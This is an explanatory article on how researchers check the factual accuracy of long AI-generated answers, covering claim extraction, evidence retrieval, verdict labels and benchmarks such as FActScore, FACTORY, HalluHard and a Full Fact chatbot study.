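# Checking the Facts in Long AI Answers When Claims Can Be Phrased Many Ways or Cannot Be Verified

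## What it takes to check a long answer

A factuality evaluation measures how much of what a language model writes is true. Developers use the results to compare models and to judge whether a new version makes fewer mistakes, and researchers use them as a training signal. The difficulty depends mostly on the length of the answer. If a question calls for a single name or date, an evaluator can write down the correct answer in advance (the reference answer) and compare the model's answer with it. A six-paragraph answer has no such reference, and each paragraph makes several statements that could each be wrong.

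SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions from OpenAI, shows the checking of short answers in close to its simplest form. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had human trainers write questions with one indisputable answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A grading model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Most of the effort goes into writing the questions. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two right answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so the trainers had to ask "which city" or "which company". They also had to avoid questions whose answers change over time. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if a second trainer, working independently, gave the same answer.

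Even so, a later check of 1,000 questions suggested that about 3% of the questions in the set had problems. Some were ambiguous, and reputable sources disagreed about others. For example, two well-known websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) have since published a cleaned version with 1,000 questions, *SimpleQA Verified*.

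Wei and colleagues chose short questions because long answers often contain "dozens of factual claims", and they left open whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long answers. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, using 3,000 short questions on 600 topics from Wikipedia. They asked 16 open models each question alone and then in a longer request that combined five questions. Almost all the models were more accurate when the question was asked alone. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. These were small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and the drop may be smaller in today's strongest systems. Still, a good score on short questions is weak evidence of accuracy in long answers, which need to be checked separately.

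### An answer about Marie Curie

Suppose someone asks a model about Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes and gets this reply, invented here as an example:

(1) "Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry."

(2) "Hers is the most inspiring story in science."

(3) "The second prize secured her reputation abroad."

(4) "She privately told a friend that she found the ceremony tiring."

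Sentence (1) contains two claims, and a checker can confirm both in a minute from the official list of laureates. Sentence (2) is an opinion, so it has no truth value to test and is uncheckable, like advice, a metaphor or a line of fiction.

Sentence (3) is much harder to check, though it looks like a plain fact, because it makes a causal claim about the chemistry prize. Someone checking it would need to know Curie's standing abroad before and after 1911, and whether the prize made the difference. A search will find biographies that mention both the prize and her fame, but the claim that one "secured" the other needs separate evidence. In their paper on *VERISCORE*, a metric that tries to extract only checkable claims, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) give the similar example of a statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent about when impeachment is proper. Splitting that statement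 into smaller facts loses the connection it asserts.

The claim that Curie made the remark to a friend (4) is also either true or false, but only a letter, a diary or the friend's own account could show which, and probably none exists.

So (2) and (4) both go unconfirmed, but for different reasons. If a search finds no evidence for or against (4), the claim is unsettled. It is still either true or false, and a newly discovered letter could show which, whereas no discovery could settle (2). A careful reader can set (2) aside from the text alone but has to search for evidence before calling (4) unsettled. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from long research reports, uses the label "inconclusive" for a claim that the evidence leaves open and "none" for a sentence with no verifiable claim in it.

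### Wording and evidence

One of two difficulties in checking any long answer is that the same fact can be worded in many ways. "Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" and "The Nobel Prize in Chemistry for 1911 went to Marie Curie" state the same fact, but a program that compares the two strings finds a mismatch. Replacing "Chemistry" with "Physics" in the first sentence barely changes the string but makes the sentence false. Similarity of text is therefore a poor guide to whether two sentences state the same fact.

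Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, trained a model to reproduce the claims and verdicts of a slower evaluation system. Their model agreed with the slower system on 23.7% of claims under exact matching, and on 71.6% when a language model judged whether two wordings meant the same thing. Paraphrases, changes of order and dropped modifiers accounted for the gap. Such differences in wording are a smaller problem for SimpleQA than for free-form paragraphs, because SimpleQA's answers are a few words long and its questions fix the form of the reply.

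The other difficulty is finding evidence. The wording of a claim doesn't show whether it is true, so the checker needs outside knowledge, which may be missing, as with Curie's remark to a friend, or out of date. For example, Huang and colleagues re-examined the claim, from an older scientific dataset, that ADHD medications do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The dataset marks it as true, in line with research from around 2011. Newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, so a verdict that was reasonable at the time may no longer be.

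Outside knowledge can also contradict itself. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of facts in English Wikipedia contradict another statement there. At that rate, an answer with thirty claims is likely to include at least one that involves a disputed fact.

### Extract, retrieve, verify

Most evaluators of long answers split the answer into units, look for evidence and combine the separate judgments. The baseline methods that *ElementCheck* (2026) compares all follow this sequence, though they differ in many details.

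In the extraction step, a language model turns the Curie answer into a list of short claims. It splits (1) in two, drops the opinion (2), and rewrites (3) and (4) so that each makes sense alone, replacing "the second prize" with "the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" and "she" with "Marie Curie". That leaves four claims. In the retrieval step, the system searches for evidence on each claim, either in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the open web, as in SAFE, a metric from 2024. In the verification step, a verifier (usually another language model) compares each claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. The last step averages the verdicts. The evidence supports two of the four claims, so the answer scores 50%.

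That figure depends on how claims are extracted and counted. If the extractor had kept the opinion as a claim, the score would be two out of five, or 40%. If the evaluator had left unsettled claims out of the count, it would be two out of two. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) show that such choices matter in practice. They used a common benchmark to compare five training methods meant to make models more factual. Changing the source of evidence, the model acting as judge or the setting for recall (how many facts count as a complete answer) changed the results more than any of the training methods did. They attribute this to the lack of ground truth for the prompts.

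The sequence is also slow. Rajendhran and colleagues counted the steps one widely used system takes to check a typical answer of 14 sentences, from which it extracts 23 claims. The system makes 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verifier, which take about 100 seconds in all. Long research reports take far longer to check. Huang and colleagues found that one report can contain hundreds of checkable statements, and that a specialist may need hours to check a single hard one.

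Some recent systems merge the steps. In *EAVer* (2026), one agent extracts the claims, groups them by the person or thing they concern, and searches only for groups containing at least one claim in which it has low confidence. OpenAI checks its own models with a grading model that has web access. For each set of prompts, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports both the share of claims with a factual error and the share of answers with at least one. These shares can differ widely. If each answer made 23 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of error, about 37% of answers would contain a mistake.

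### FActScore and the biographies

Researchers had split sentences into smaller claims for fact-checking before, but *FActScore* (2023) made splitting and checking a standard way to score whole answers. Min, Krishna and colleagues asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then checked each fact against English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request.

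The small unit had a good reason behind it. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single mark for a whole sentence would have hidden a good deal. For an answer y and a knowledge source C, the score is

f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that C supports) / (number of atomic facts in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts that it did not decline to answer. This is factual precision. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge each fact. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores. A short, cautious biography can score very well on precision alone, which is why later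 metrics such as F1@K add a measure of recall.

Min and colleagues acknowledged that the score assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They picked biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions roughly hold there, which also meant that most problems with evidence did not show up. Biographies consist largely of dates, jobs and titles, with few claims like the one about Curie's reputation abroad. Everyone in the sample had a Wikipedia page, so there was always something to check against. The score also measures support from Wikipedia instead of truth. "Not supported" covers both facts that Wikipedia contradicts and facts that it never mentions, so Curie's remark to a friend would count against the model.

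Min and colleagues took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support, and searched the whole web for them. Three had support elsewhere, including one about the publication of a memoir that Wikipedia did not mention. In a separate sample of 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, five were subjective statements, which no source could have confirmed. These problems are tolerable for biographies, but there is little reason to expect them to stay this small for answers about medicine or the causes of a war.

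The setting also reduced the wording problem. The verifier judges whether a passage supports a claim, so it never has to match one fixed answer, and there are few ways to paraphrase names and dates anyway. The problem returned when Min and colleagues tried another method, in which a model turns each fact into a question, answers it from the evidence and compares the two answers. The model turned the fact that Samuel Oboh is an architect into a question about Oboh's job. The expected answer was "Architect" and the answer from the evidence was "Vice President". Both are correct, but the method marked the fact as unsupported.

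### Three verdicts

FActScore's two-way split was coarser than the labels fact-checking research already used. In 2018, *FEVER*, by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, introduced 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by extracting and altering information from Wikipedia. Annotators then labeled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. For the first two labels, they also had to find the sentences that justified their choice, whereas earlier work on entailment had given people the passage to judge against.

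Most later schemes descend from these labels under varying names. In the terms used from here on:

- A claim is **supported** if the evidence backs every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts it.
- A claim is **contradicted** if a reliable source conflicts with at least one part and no equally strong source backs that part. "Curie won the 1910 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" would be one.
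- A claim is **unsettled** if the evidence is silent, covers only some of its parts, or conflicts with no clear way to decide.

It is easy to confuse a claim that the evidence contradicts with one that it leaves unsettled. One FEVER claim was "Shakira is Canadian", and Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators to label the claim NotEnoughInfo rather than refuted, since a person can hold two citizenships. Refuting it would take more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had refused Shakira citizenship.

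A verdict therefore depends on both the claim and the evidence used to check it. FEVER's annotators worked from Wikipedia and were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim, so some of their NotEnoughInfo labels might have changed with more sources or more time. An opinion such as (2) should never reach this stage, because none of the three verdicts fits it.

Many metrics, including FActScore, label a claim "unsupported" whether the evidence contradicts it or leaves it unsettled. Song and colleagues did the same because direct contradictions were rare. When their annotators compared 320 claims with Google search results, 144 lacked support, but the results directly contradicted only 9 of those.

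## Designing questions and answer formats that leave claims checkable

Most of the unsupported claims that Song and colleagues' annotators found could be neither confirmed nor contradicted. The number of such claims depends partly on the question. "When did Curie win her Nobel Prizes?" leads to claims that can be checked against a list of laureates, while "How did Curie change science?" leads to claims about influence and some opinions. Designers can reduce unverifiable statements before grading by filtering the questions, making the model cite its sources, or writing out a correct answer in advance, though each of these makes the test less like ordinary use.

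### Filtering the prompts

LongFact, a set of about 2,000 prompts released in 2024 with the SAFE metric, had little filtering. A language model wrote the prompts from a list of topics, and no human checked them. *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the flawed prompts that resulted. One asks "Who is Emilia Chico?", but the name is too obscure for a checker to find much evidence either way. Another asks about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which dates from 1494, almost three centuries before the country existed.

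FactBench, a prompt set filtered automatically from existing datasets, has other problems. One prompt asks for the strongest countries in the video game Civilization 5, which is a matter of opinion. Another asks for the latest 50 versions of the Linux kernel, so the right answer keeps changing. A third asks what might happen if a country cut the sales tax on public transport.

Prompts that ask for opinions can lower a model's score without testing what it knows. If a model names its favorite Civilization countries, a search probably can't confirm or refute the claims, but they still count against the model. Chen and colleagues estimate that 16% of FactBench's hard prompts ask for opinions, based on words such as "best" and "top". This measure is rough, since it would also count a question about a car's top speed, but the problem clearly extends beyond a few odd examples.

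FACTORY is Meta's attempt to remove such prompts and still end up with a difficult set. Chen and colleagues used the titles in a 2021 copy of Wikipedia as search queries on a large text collection, and had language models write questions from the retrieved passages. They then had Meta's Llama models try to answer, and dropped the questions that the models judged unanswerable from the passages. Using a version of VERISCORE, they checked the remaining answers against the same collection and kept a question only if the Llama models' factual precision on it was below 60%.

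After that, 39 annotators spent about five minutes reviewing each surviving prompt. A prompt had to ask for facts, make sense without further context, have an answer that could be found in trustworthy public sources and would stay the same over time, and not invite an unsafe reply. The annotators also had to give a web address with at least some relevant information. They edited prompts that fell short and rejected those that needed a complete rewrite. About 20% of the prompts were edited or rejected, and 10,156 remained.

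The resulting prompts are longer and more specific than LongFact's questions. One asks what challenges Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons as head coach of Cape Town City FC, and how the team did in league and cup competitions. Even this prompt's answers are only partly checkable, because league tables can settle the second half but people may disagree about what counted as a challenge.

To see how hard the set was, Chen and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave each model relevant passages to work from. Annotators searched the web for evidence on the claims in 100 sentences from each model's answers on each benchmark, spending about 12 minutes on each sentence. For most models, factual precision was above 90% on LongFact, about 85% on FactBench's hard prompts, 75% on FACTORY and 60% on a "hard split" of 421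 FACTORY prompts. The answers were about the same length on all the benchmarks, so length doesn't explain the drop.

On the hard split, people found no support online for about 40% of the claims. This does not mean that 40% were false, because the figure combines contradicted claims with unsettled ones. The selection method may have raised the share of unsettled claims, because the filter keeps prompts with low automatic scores, and a low score can mean either that the Llama models got the facts wrong or that the text collection had nothing on the subject. The web addresses help only somewhat, since they show that some relevant information exists but not that every detail of a long answer can be checked. Chen and colleagues object that missing evidence makes FactBench look harder than it is, and the objection probably applies to FACTORY too, though less strongly. Separate figures for contradicted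 and unsettled claims would show how much missing evidence affects FACTORY.

The hard split is also somewhat circular. Chen and colleagues picked prompts on which certain Claude and GPT models reached a precision of around 50%, and then included Claude and GPT models in the test. Those models' low scores result partly from this selection.

Another experiment suggests the difficulty is nonetheless real. Chen and colleagues took 100 hard prompts and replaced each with an average of two generic questions about the people and things it named. Without retrieved passages, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on these simple questions but still worse than models usually do on older benchmarks. So the models lacked basic knowledge of the subjects, and asking for specific details worsened their performance further.

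Most LongFact topics have the opposite weakness of being too well documented. One prompt asks for an overview of the International Monetary Fund, which a model with access to Wikipedia can answer by returning the article's first paragraph. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD* that OpenAI's GPT-5 models reached error rates of around 1% on LongFact even without web search. The claims are easy to check, but with so few errors the benchmark can hardly separate one good model from another, and the grader's mistakes may matter as much as the model's. SimpleQA has nearly the same problem. GPT-5 with web search and extended reasoning answers 95.1% of its short questions correctly, which is close to the highest score possible given that some of the questions are faulty.

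Filtering makes a question set less realistic, since people do ask chatbots for the latest version of a program or the likely effect of a tax cut. A set without such questions provides little evidence of how a model handles them. Leaving out unanswerable questions also removes a chance to test whether a model will decline to answer rather than guess. Fan and colleagues tested this separately with 350 short questions, some about artworks and research papers that did not exist and others about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that training data may contain a few traces of an obscure paper, which would give a model some chance of guessing right.

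A good question doesn't guarantee a checkable answer, either. A question about Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes would pass all of FACTORY's rules, but the invented reply in the previous section still contained an opinion and a private remark to a friend. To deal with this, Chen and colleagues told the model in every prompt to give as many specific details as possible, such as names, numbers and dates. That should produce more claims that can be checked with a search. But few users ask for answers in this form, and the instruction may lead a model to include low-confidence details.

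### Requiring citations

In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues left the questions open-ended but told the models to support factual claims with citations in the running text. A checker can then look in the cited source instead of searching the whole web for relevant evidence.

The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in coding. Most of the legal questions come from an existing, verified set, and the rest resemble those in past California bar exams. A language model wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers are well known, with over 1,000 citations, and half are obscure, with 5 to 30. The medical questions come from published guidelines, such as those of NICE, the British body that advises on treatment. Using these sources ensures that most questions have at least one relevant document,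 without fixing a single correct answer.

Each conversation has three turns. A second language model plays the user, reads the conversation so far and asks two natural follow-up questions, each with the same instruction to cite. This is closer to how people use chatbots than a single question is, and it reveals errors that would otherwise be missed. In law, research and medicine, the models made more errors in later turns. In the research conversations, between about 4% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. However, the test differs somewhat between models, because the follow-up questions depend on what each model has already said.

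For each claim, the judge (a language model with web access) checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether it contains what the answer attributes to it. Fan and colleagues count the claim as a hallucination if it fails either check. In their example, a sentence cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation is accurate, but SimpleQA excludes such questions, so checking only that the paper is real would miss the error.

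Citations make little sense for code, so the judge instead looks for invented items, such as packages or functions that do not exist. For instance, a model might call read_jsonl from the data library pandas, which has no such function. The judge reads the whole answer because the model may have defined a seemingly invented function a few lines earlier.

When the benchmark appeared in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the best result, at about 30%. The table gives the rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search. The first three rows show shares of claims, and the coding row shows shares of whole answers with at least one error.

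| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped a great deal in research and medicine. With search, error rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2 in law and for Opus 4.5 in coding, but both rises are small enough that they could be due to chance. The two models are now about a year old, so the rates are a better guide to where search helps than to how often current models make mistakes.

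The separate tests show that search did more to fix sources that did not exist as described than to fix misreported content. Without search, 38.6% of Opus 4.5's claims in the research questions failed the test of whether the source exists as described, compared with 7.0% with search. For GPT-5.2, the share fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. Even with search, the source did not back the claim in 29.5% of cases for Opus 4.5 and 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from their search results. So a model could find the right paper and still have to guess at the details.

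They also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which they think explains much of the difference between the two. If so, Opus 4.5's lead partly reflects its choice of easier sources. A general statement backed by an encyclopedia is safer than a detailed one that depends on a passage deep in a paper, though a specialist may find the detailed one more useful.

A true claim can fail a citation test. If a model correctly writes that Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry but cites a paper on radium that never mentions the prize, the claim counts as a hallucination. The instructions for legal questions are especially strict. A correct description of a real case fails if the citation gives the wrong year, and a claim fails if the source supports only part of it. So a hallucination rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of what the model wrote was false.

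The test also misses errors, most obviously in claims without a citation. The program that extracts claims takes only those that name a source and state what it says, and the rest don't affect the score. A model that cites sources only for well-supported claims will therefore seem more accurate than it is. If an answer makes ten claims, cites sources for five, and one of those five fails the check, the measured error rate is 20%. If three of the uncited claims are also false, 40% of all the claims are faulty.

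The number of cited claims varies in practice. In the legal conversations, Fan and colleagues aimed to sample five claims from each of 300 answers. They got 1,477 from GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting but 1,184 from Opus 4.5 at its lowest, so some answers had fewer than five claims that qualified. An evaluator who uses this format should report the share of claims that carry a citation next to the error rate. If that share falls while the error rate improves, the improvement may just come from the model citing less.

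The benchmark measures whether the cited document supports a claim, not whether the document is correct. An answer that accurately cited a mistaken source, such as the outdated research on ADHD medications and heart disease, would pass both tests. The judge is also instructed not to record a hallucination when it can't open a page, so a hallucinated claim may go unrecorded because its source is inaccessible. The web search comparison excluded Google's Gemini models because the judge could not open the links that Google's search service returned.

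The citation rule probably makes the task harder, as well as making answers easier to check. Few people ask for a source after every statement, and a model without web search has to produce the citations from memory. Fan and colleagues say hallucinations are most common with obscure facts and with detailed claims that include citations. The gap between 1% on LongFact and 60% for Opus 4.5 without search therefore reflects harder questions, the demand for sources and a stricter definition of error. Running the same questions without the citation rule, and checking the claims in the usual way, would help separate these effects.

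### Writing the answers in advance

SimpleQA's method of fixing the right answer beforehand can also work for longer answers, if someone is willing to write them. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers 22 questions about public life in the UK, from simple factual ones to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff wrote a benchmark answer to each question and marked the replies by hand.

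They marked the replies on five criteria. Factuality covers whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence fairly. Transparency covers sources and whether the chatbot admits uncertainty, and timeliness covers whether information is outdated. Consistency requires materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings of the question. Civic responsibility includes balance on democratically important questions and not spreading misinformation. A fact-checker can't judge all of this as true or false. For example, two careful people can agree on every fact in an answer about asylum policy and still disagree about whether it is balanced.

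Many of the replies were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation about the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current. They also varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

Many rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but several models gave a single answer as if one nation's rule applied everywhere. This omission is easy to miss when a program checks claims one at a time. For example, the invented claim "Patients pay a charge for each prescription" is true in England but false in the other three nations, where prescriptions are free. A verifier that happens to find an English health service page will mark the claim as supported, but a person with a benchmark answer that sets out each nation's rule will see at once that the other three are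 missing.

Hand-written answers also help with unsettled claims, because their writers have time to examine the evidence and can say in the benchmark answer where it is mixed. A chatbot then loses marks for stating one side as certain, but not for explaining the uncertainty. With a claim-by-claim score such as FActScore, an honest account of an open question may score no higher than a confident guess.

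Full Fact could also keep the questions about current policy that FACTORY's rules exclude. These questions are closer to what the public needs from a chatbot. For example, someone who asks what ID to take to a polling station needs the current rule. But someone has to rewrite the benchmark answer whenever a policy changes, or the evaluation will penalize chatbots that are up to date.

Asking the same questions every day shows how much a chatbot's answers vary, which a single round can't. If a chatbot is right on six days out of seven, a one-off test will most likely record it as correct, even though many of its users get the wrong answer. Twenty-two questions a day over ten weeks produce about 1,540 replies for each chatbot. Because these replies cover only 22 questions, they are a good measure of how stable the answers are but a much more limited measure of the chatbot's accuracy across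 topics. A chatbot that does well on all 22 could still do badly on questions about pensions or school admissions.

More questions would mean more work writing answers and marking replies by hand. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises a benchmark that is publicly available and open to audit, and the first report includes the questions and the benchmark answers. Readers can therefore dispute an answer they think is wrong or one-sided, which matters a lot on subjects like asylum. But developers can also read the answers, and a model that has seen them in training may improve on these questions without becoming more reliable on others. Using fresh questions in each round would reduce this problem but make results less directly comparable over time.

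Even a careful benchmark answer covers only what its writers thought to include. A chatbot's reply on voter ID may also include the history of the law, an estimate of how many people lack ID, and advice about applying early. Someone still has to decide which of those extra statements to check.

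## Deciding which statements can be checked

Most evaluators use a filter to decide which statements can be checked. The filter is usually a set of instructions in the prompt used to extract claims. It should keep every checkable claim and drop the other statements, but it can mistakenly keep opinions and trivia or discard checkable claims.

FActScore and SAFE do little filtering of this kind, so they mostly err by keeping too many claims. Song and colleagues give examples from SAFE's output, such as "I am 1000% better" (an opinion) and "My grandpa assembled a TV" (true or false, but impossible to check by searching). SAFE also extracted "3.2 is a number" and split one remark about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Opinions lower the score, while trivia raise it because they are almost always true.

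Discarded claims are harder to notice because they don't appear in the results. If the filter drops a sentence with a false date, the answer's score goes up, and readers can't tell why from the score alone.

### Three working definitions

For VERISCORE, Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state "with all necessary modifiers". An event is a change, such as the founding of Nvidia in 1993, and a state is a condition, such as Westborough being a town in Massachusetts. The modifiers are the details of time, place or identity that show which person or event the claim is about. "Martha had passed away", a claim from their study, describes an event but can't be checked without knowing which Martha it means.

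*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a set of prompts and an evaluator that uses a language model to split each answer into small units and sort them into types, including facts, instructions, questions and remarks about the answer itself. The evaluator checks objective statements, such as the memory bandwidth of a graphics card, as well as statements that depend on context or a point of view, such as that the difference between two cards is "relatively small". Checking the latter example requires both bandwidths and some idea of what counts as small.

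In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) reprint a more detailed FactBench test and use it to train a model to write checkable claims. A language model applies the test to each claim without seeing any evidence. To pass, a claim must be specific, objective and about the past or present. Speculation about the future fails unless it includes a condition, as in "if X were to happen, then Y would occur". A claim that uses a word such as "suitable" fails unless it defines the word in measurable terms. However, "more suitable" can pass if it implies a trend that someone could assess, for example from economic or physical facts.

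*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) sets rules for extracting checkable claims from answers to patients, which mix facts with sympathy and instructions. Its extractor drops expressions of empathy ("Your pain can be very tiring") and narrative about the patient or the conversation ("I spoke with your doctor"). It keeps instructions but rewrites them as statements, because medical references don't contain sentences like "Take ibuprofen for your pain". For example, it turned a Yahoo! user's advice not to overheat during a fever into "It is important for people with a fever to avoid overheating", which a textbook could support.

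MedScore's rule on narrative does not clearly separate uncheckable statements from unsettled claims. "I spoke with your doctor" is either true or false, and MedScore drops it only because no medical library could show which. FactBench's test, by contrast, does not depend on whether evidence exists. Dropping such claims avoids penalizing a model for harmless remarks, but it can also hide inventions. If a chatbot has never contacted the doctor, a patient would want to know that the sentence is false.

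### Hard cases

The table shows how each set of rules would probably treat the claims in the Curie answer and in three harder sentences, which are also invented. The entries are based on reading the written rules, and a language model applying those rules may decide differently.

| Statement | VERISCORE | FactBench's detailed test | MedScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. | Keep | Keep | Keep |
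| Hers is the most inspiring story in science. | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| The 1911 prize secured her reputation abroad. | Keep | Unclear | Keep |
| She privately told a friend that she found the 1911 ceremony tiring. | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Radium was more suitable than X-rays for treating small tumors. | Unclear | Keep | Keep |
| If Curie had used shielding, she would have lived longer. | Drop | Keep | Keep, with the condition |
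| Wear gloves to handle her notebooks, which are still radioactive. | Keep the fact | Keep the fact | Keep the fact and restate the advice |

The claim about Curie's reputation resembles one that Song and colleagues discuss, that a 1968 karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. The Norris claim might describe a single state or combine an event (the victory) with two states. Their definition doesn't settle which, and they acknowledge that it is "a working definition rather than a formal one". The Curie sentence is hard to classify under FactBench's test for a different reason: it is about the past but relies on a "reputation" that has no agreed measure.

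The treatment of "more suitable" also depends on fine distinctions. Among the examples that Liu and Wang reprint, "Gold could be more viable for use in consumer electronics if its price drops" counts as checkable. The claim that obese people without metabolic problems can be healthy does not, because it leaves "healthy" undefined. But a researcher could choose a definition and test the health claim against medical records, which might be easier than testing the one about gold.

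The rules differ most clearly on conditional statements. One of VERISCORE's worked examples is a sentence that quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett and adds that NBA history might have been different if he had played elsewhere. The correct output keeps the quotation and drops the speculation. FactBench's test counts a guess about gold as checkable, namely that it could get cheaper if people no longer wanted it for jewelry, on the grounds that a judge can assess the statement's logic and plausibility. But plausibility is a weaker standard than truth, and the word "could" makes the statement almost impossible to contradict.

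MedScore keeps conditional statements whole because leaving them out of medical answers would remove much of what matters to a patient. Separating the condition from the rest can create a false claim. For example, FActScore's method extracted "The tests are rare" from an answer that said a doctor might recommend a specialist if the tests were rare.

Advice can also contain factual claims. A Yahoo! user answering a question about losing weight fast mentioned starvation and laxatives, recommended neither, and added that quick weight loss is never healthy. MedScore's extractor produced three claims from this answer, including "Quick weight loss is not healthy". VERISCORE's extractor found nothing to check. Its instructions exclude advice, but the remark about quick weight loss is a general statement about health, so the extractor seems to have applied the rule too broadly.

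### How VERISCORE extracts claims

VERISCORE's extractor goes through an answer one sentence at a time. It gives the language model each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, and marks the sentence to focus on. If the text answers a question, the extractor puts the question before this excerpt. For other texts, if the paragraph is longer than five sentences, it puts the paragraph's first sentence there instead.

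The model extracts claims only from the marked sentence and uses the other sentences in the window to fill in names, dates and places. When it reaches the sentence about Curie's reputation, for example, the window includes the earlier sentence about her two prizes, so the model can identify the prize. The prompt excludes stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, advice and instructions from extraction. If nothing is left, the model writes "No verifiable claim."

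Song and colleagues compared the extractor with SAFE's on 15 texts from each of eight datasets, ranging from Wikipedia articles to Reddit stories. Three raters saw both lists of claims for each text and chose the one with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. In 360 judgments, they preferred SAFE's list 26 times, and 19 of those preferences were slight. All three agreed on 99 of the 120 texts. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77.

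VERISCORE clearly removes more of what the raters considered unverifiable, but the comparison somewhat favored it. Song and colleagues saved time and money by leaving out SAFE's final step, which removes claims it judges irrelevant. They also reported no rate for missed claims, and a rater comparing two lists may notice a stray opinion more easily than a missing fact.

The number of claims extracted per sentence is another way to check the filter. In answers written by GPT-4, VERISCORE extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from stories, 0.92 from replies to general chatbot requests, 2.08 from biographies and 2.31 from continuations of non-fiction books. This is roughly the order one would expect, which suggests that the filter can tell fiction from factual writing. It doesn't show that the filter picks the right sentences within a text. The stories averaged 34 sentences and yielded about one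 claim per story. Song and colleagues examined the few claims extracted from two models' stories and found that 17% of one model's and 29% of the other's were unverifiable.

### Measuring both errors

Measuring how often filters keep or discard too much requires sentences labeled by hand. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) used 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three annotators marked whether each of 6,490 sentences contained a verifiable claim, without considering whether evidence for it existed. About 63% of the sentences used in the comparison contained one.

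Metropolitansky and Larson then ran several filters on the sentences, all using GPT-4o. The table includes Claimify, which is their own system, and Factcheck-GPT, an older system that sorts sentences into factual claims, opinions and other types.

| Filter | Sentences with a claim that it dropped | Sentences without a claim that it kept |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.5% | 93.5% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 3.9% | 43.5% |
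| Claimify | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| VERISCORE | 32.2% | 2.1% |

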